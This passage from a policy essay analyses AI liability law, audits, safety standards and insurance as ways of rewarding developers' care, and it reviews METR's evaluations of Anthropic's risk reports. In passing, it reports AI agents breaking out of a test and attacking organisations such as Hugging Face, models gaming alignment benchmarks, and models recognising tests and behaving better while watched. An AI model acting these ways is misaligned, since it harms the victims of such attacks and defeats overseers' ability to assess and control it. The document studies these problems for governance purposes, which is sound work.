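Companies can generally escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, although member states can remove this defence. The test is whether the most advanced scientific knowledge would have revealed the defect, not whether the company knew about it, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding research into its own model. A developer also can't defend itself by showing that a product was safe at launch if a later update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, made it dangerous. This avoids the weakness of Michigan's drug immunity, which continued to protect companies after they learned of new dangers.

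The duty to disclose evidence is less complete because it covers only evidence the company has. A developer that never logged its agent's actions has no logs to hand over, so it may avoid a presumption that the Future of Life Institute's bill would allow.

The directive also leaves out many victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they did not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they did not use for work at all. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Consumer groups wanted the presumptions because ordinary people cannot inspect a model. But a developer may be just as unable to prove that an opaque model was not defective, and could have to pay for harm that the model did not cause.

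The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have filled some of these gaps by making it easier for claimants, including companies, to sue for negligence under national law. If a claimant proved that a developer had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. For high-risk systems, the relevant duties came largely from the AI Act, so obeying the Act would have protected a developer from the presumption. A careful developer would therefore have gained more from compliance than it does under the Product Liability Directive.

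The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised product rules made it unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading work on it in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. Parliament was still divided over reviving the proposal in October 2026. The summer's attacks strengthen the case for reviving it, since the main victims were organisations that the product rules do not cover. But even under the proposal, those organisations would have had to prove that the developer was at fault, and nobody yet knows what containment a court would consider reasonable for agents that broke out of a test.

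## Measuring care through audits, safety standards and insurance

Strict liability can reward care without anyone observing it, because careful developers have fewer accidents. Other rewards, such as a lower penalty, a defence in court or a cheaper insurance policy, go to developers that someone has judged to be careful. Standards bodies, auditors and insurers can help make that judgement, but all of them will sometimes get it wrong.

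### Two kinds of mistake

An assessor can give credit to a careless developer or deny it to a careful one. Suppose a law takes $10 million off the penalty for developers that an assessor considers careful. Careful developers get the reduction 80% of the time, and careless ones get it 40% of the time. The reduction is then worth $8 million on average to a careful developer and $4 million to a careless one, so the effective reward for care is only $4 million. In general,

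*effective reward = (c − k) × R*

where *c* is the share of careful developers that get the credit, *k* the share of careless ones that get it, and *R* the size of the reduction.

Crediting careless developers and denying credit to careful ones shrink the reward for care equally. Raising a careful developer's chance of credit from 80% to 90% adds $1 million to the reward, and so does lowering a careless developer's chance from 40% to 30%. But crediting careless developers makes carelessness cheaper, while denying credit to careful ones raises the cost of operating responsibly.

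A legislature can partly make up for an inaccurate assessor by offering a larger penalty reduction. If care costs $5 million more than it saves in other ways, a $10 million reduction is too small, but a $15 million reduction gives an effective reward of $6 million. The larger reduction also gives careless developers another $2 million on average, unless the legislature raises the default penalty too. If the assessor credits careful and careless developers equally often, no reduction is large enough to make care worthwhile.

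Developers can also change how careful they appear to an assessor. Suppose a careless developer can pay consultants $1 million to improve its safety documents, which raises its chance of credit from 40% to 70%. It gains $3 million in expected reductions, or $2 million after the fee, so the careful developer's advantage falls from $4 million to $2 million. If real care costs $3 million, improving the documents is now more profitable than taking real care.

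### How standards lose touch with safety

A safety standard makes assessment cheaper and more predictable, since the developer knows in advance what the assessor will look for. However, a standard can go out of date quickly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a standards body took two years to write a standard, the tasks would become 64 times as long in the meantime. A rule that a person must check every step might suit a five-minute task but would be hard to follow for one that lasts more than five hours.

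An outdated standard causes both kinds of mistake. A developer that keeps using a safeguard attackers have learned to get around receives credit, while one that has replaced it with something better does not.

Developers can also influence what a standard requires. They know the most about their own models, so the people writing the standard need their help. But developers have an interest in recommending things they already do. If every developer already meets a requirement, careful and careless ones get credit equally often, so the effective reward for care is zero. A developer with a large safety team may instead ask for requirements that its smaller competitors can't afford. Such requirements may improve safety, but they may also mostly reduce competition.

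Companies can treat even a good standard as a box-ticking exercise. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argued that companies use compliance programmes as insurance against criminal liability. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, a company's culpability depends heavily on whether senior managers took part in the crime. A company can therefore spend just enough on compliance to present the crime as the work of a "wayward" employee, then help prosecutors build a case against that employee. Once the company has shifted the risk, it has less reason to prevent further crimes.

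An AI developer could forbid engineers to release a model without full testing, yet set a launch date that leaves no time for it. If the model then hurt someone, the company could point to the written rule and blame the engineer who broke it.

In 2003, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance programmes prevent misconduct and suggested that many exist for show, which she called "cosmetic compliance". If she is right, a law that gives companies credit for having a programme rewards them for spending money on something that may not make anyone safer.

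The evidence for this pessimistic view is limited. Laufer called the evidence on whether programmes work equivocal, which does not show that they fail. He noted that small private businesses accounted for more than 95% of corporate convictions, while large companies usually avoided conviction. That fits his theory, but large companies may also avoid conviction because they have better lawyers or more effective programmes. Courts have hardly ever given companies credit for a programme at sentencing, so any protection companies get from one probably comes mostly from prosecutors deciding not to charge them.

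### Testing the model instead of the paperwork

Assessors can counter box-ticking by measuring results, for example by attacking a model directly instead of asking whether its developer has a red-teaming policy. Suppose a careful developer's model fails 1% of standard attacks and a careless one's fails 5%. In a test of 1,000 attacks, the assessor can expect about 10 failures from the first and 50 from the second. A limit of 30 failures would separate them almost perfectly, so nearly the full $10 million reduction would serve as a reward for care.

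Accident records are much less informative about care when accidents are rare. In the three-level example, standard care leaves a 5% chance of a $100 million accident and high care leaves a 1% chance. If a law gave the $10 million reduction to every developer that had avoided an accident, 95% of developers taking standard care and 99% of those taking high care would get it, so high care would raise a developer's expected reward by only $400,000.

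Test results can also mislead, because developers can train a model to pass the tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to know whether a model scores well on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether it behaves as its developer intends, only because training taught it to game them. An assessor can limit this by keeping the test questions secret, but secrecy may not help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

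Care is hardest to measure for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She worries that people are talking about auditing before there is enough to audit. For more ordinary failures, such as leaking private data or helping with a known type of cyberattack, an assessor can test the behaviour directly.

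### A proposal for frontier AI audits

A test of one model reveals little about how its developer protects model weights or decides when to release a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The auditors would get confidential information, check the company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices.

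The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. This is the best that current audits achieve, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

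These levels matter for liability because the developers that least deserve credit may be the most willing to mislead an auditor. A careless developer that can hide its failures from a level 1 audit may get credit as often as a careful one. A law could reasonably reduce liability slightly for a level 1 audit and more for a level 2 audit.

An audit can also become outdated within days or weeks, as a developer changes its model or users find new ways to misuse it. The proposal would have auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and a finding would lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer held. A year-long certificate issued in January would lapse in April if users found a reliable way around the developer's safeguards that month. New releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews, and automated monitoring would cover the features that change fastest.

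Developers that choose and pay their auditors have a reason to look for lenient ones. Suppose a strict auditor passes 85% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones, while a lenient auditor passes 95% and 60%. If every developer used the strict auditor, a $10 million reduction for passing would give an effective reward for care of $7.5 million. But both kinds of developer are more likely to pass with the lenient one, so even a careful developer that prefers a strict audit has a financial reason not to choose it. If they all choose the lenient auditor, the reward falls to $3.5 million.

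Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Such a body could work well against fraud and obvious negligence by auditors, but it would be harder to discipline an auditor for being too lenient about a risk that nobody can measure reliably.

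### Protection for developers that act on an audit

Like an internal search for failures, an audit can increase a developer's liability, because the auditor's report may help victims sue. The proposal recommends targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Protection would depend on auditors following established best practices. It should not leave victims with nobody to sue, which could happen if the auditor were immune for overlooking a fault and the developer were immune because it had passed the audit.

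A legislature could apply the same principle to developers. If a developer found a fault through an audit, disclosed it and corrected it, the law could reduce its fines and punitive damages but still require it to compensate anyone already hurt. The reduction should depend on all three steps, because past victims would not know who had harmed them if the developer fixed the fault quietly, and a developer that disclosed a fault without fixing it would face lower penalties for harm it could still prevent.

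This resembles the EPA's Audit Policy, which doesn't reduce penalties for violations found through legally required monitoring. If a legislature made AI audits compulsory and copied that exception, developers would gain nothing from helping an auditor find problems. The legislature could instead offer a smaller reduction for faults found in compulsory audits than for those developers found on their own.

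### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR show what outside evaluators can currently verify. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes eight main claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from a model with pervasive misalignment it had failed to detect. An evaluator can examine the reasoning and evidence behind such a claim, but no test directly shows whether it is true.

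In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

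A law that gave credit for a finding of low risk could reward a developer with poor safeguards and a weak model as much as one with excellent safeguards and a powerful model, because both could get the same overall verdict. To avoid this, the law would need to tie credit to the evaluator's findings about safeguards, which in this case were much less favourable than the overall verdict.

An earlier review, by METR (2026) in May, reached a similarly mixed conclusion about Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim, but partly because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report, such as METR's own evaluations. It found that a survey of how people used the model was too small and imprecise to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer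 as a "no". A regulator that only checked whether the company had published a risk report would have missed these weaknesses.

Evaluators then got much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

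Deeper access did not let the public check these judgements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A court that gave Anthropic credit based on that assessment would have to trust METR's judgement or obtain the evidence itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to a company's board and sometimes to regulators, which would allow at least one more check.

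*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff for this role, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks independence rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

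METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic despite these ties, but they don't resolve the point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A law that gave credit for audits could partly address this problem by withdrawing the credit from any developer that ended an audit early or blocked its publication.

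An outside review can be useful even before the evaluators reach a conclusion. Anthropic, for example, came across its fourth hacking incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

### From assessment to premium

An insurer has a stronger reason than most auditors to judge care accurately, because it pays when it underestimates a risk. It starts by asking how a company's AI system works, what safeguards it has and who oversees it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers also run or require performance tests and red-teaming. The insurer then bases the premium on the test results, the safeguards and the industry in which the company uses the system. It can keep monitoring the company and change the premium at renewal.

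This could matter for a developer like the one with only $30 million available for damages, which takes no care without insurance because it has too little to lose. The table shows that developer's expected total cost if the law makes it strictly liable and requires it to insure against the whole $100 million accident. The premium is due before any accident and, for simplicity, covers only expected damages, not the insurer's own costs.

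| Insurance ($ million) | No care | Standard care | High care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | No care |
| Full cover, premium reflects care | 10 | 7 | 6 | High care |
| Full cover, same $10 million premium for everyone | 10 | 12 | 15 | No care |

If the insurer can observe how much care the developer takes, the premium falls from $10 million with no care to $1 million with high care. The developer then faces the same costs as a strictly liable company that can pay for any accident. If the insurer can't observe care, the developer pays the same premium whatever it does and has no reason to spend money on safety, a problem economists call moral hazard.

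Most insurers will fall somewhere in between. Suppose the developer is choosing between standard and high care, and the insurer gives the low premium to 80% of developers with high care and 40% of those with standard care. High care then raises the developer's chance of getting the $4 million discount by 40 percentage points, which is worth $1.6 million on average. High care costs an extra $3 million, so the developer stays with standard care.

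A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer has to pay, can restore some of the incentive. With a deductible of $70 million, high care would reduce the developer's expected payments under the deductible by $2.8 million and its expected premium on the other $30 million of cover by about $0.5 million. Together, these savings are more than the $3 million cost of the extra care. But a developer with only $30 million can't pay a $70 million deductible. For such a company, the insurer would do better to require high care as a condition of the policy and check that the company complies.

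### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can do the most good where companies' other incentives to take care are weak. Those incentives can be weak when a company has too little money to pay for an accident, expects the government to rescue it, is racing competitors for customers, or has founders who are too confident that nothing will go wrong.

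These conditions are more likely to matter for catastrophes that hurt third parties than for everyday product faults, which customers already punish. Insurance may therefore add little to a company's incentive to fix a chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers.

Insurers also have reasons not to supervise their customers closely. If they compete for market share, they may charge too little and ask too few questions. If one insurer pays for safety research, its competitors may benefit without contributing. Trout also cites critics' examples of insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Insurers, like their customers, save money when victims can't prove who harmed them. If victims can trace only 20% of the harm to a developer, the premium will reflect only that 20%, and the insurer may advise the developer not to look for the rest.

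Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to buy ordinary AI insurance. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut it, and the members of a mutual would have a reason to monitor each other because they share the cost of accidents. The requirement would rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the business they insure, because a developer insured this way would face no outside scrutiny.

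Under this plan, a handful of developers might agree on lenient terms, especially if each expected the others to inspect it in return. A single insurer would also face less competitive pressure to lower a premium that was too high for a careful member. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the article.

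Trout also finds that insurance works best with liability that doesn't depend on fault or that falls on one party alone. An insurer can then estimate how likely an accident is without also predicting what a jury will consider reasonable. If strict liability were combined with insurance, insurers would largely replace courts in assessing care, and would do so before an accident instead of after it.

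One reason not to grant certified developers blanket immunity is that they would have no liability to insure, so no insurer would lose money when a certificate turned out to be worthless. Trout and colleagues suggest using certification in ways that leave liability in place. Insurers would consider which standards a developer had passed an audit against, and governments could recognise effective private standards in their guidance or procurement rules. A certified developer might then pay a lower premium, but the insurer would still have a reason to question the certificate.

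Two precedents are encouraging. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Later, a project that pooled data on malpractice claims helped doctors develop safer practices and contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. But in both cases people could learn from many similar accidents. A frontier developer may never have a catastrophe, and its first could be too large for any insurer to cover.

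### What insurance covers now

Most insurance against harm from AI agents was "silent" in July 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, meaning that older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability covered the risk without mentioning it. Insurers had generally not priced this risk, so a company with silent cover may pay the same premium whether it tests its agents thoroughly or not at all, as in the last row of the table.

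Insurers may also be too optimistic about their customers. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so they do not show how many underwriters were wrong.

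Some insurers have added exclusions for AI. An exclusion gives the insured company more reason to take care if it can afford the damages, because it has to pay them itself. If it can't afford them, the exclusion mainly leaves victims with less money. Policies that explicitly cover AI have begun to appear, but their terms are inconsistent.

Insurers have a particular reason to be cautious about agents: three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all come from the same defect, it has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

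For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. This would help insurers stay solvent, but it would also weaken developers' incentive to make safer models. If a business paid a lower premium for using a safer model, it would have a reason to pay the developer more for that model. The exclusion would remove much of this discount.

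Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share incident data, develop standards and study how failures could spread. Covering the largest catastrophes would need other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster, or government support. Government support would preserve developers' incentive to take care only if they paid for it according to their risk. If taxpayers covered every loss above a certain amount for free, a developer would save nothing by making a disaster smaller unless the damage fell below that amount.
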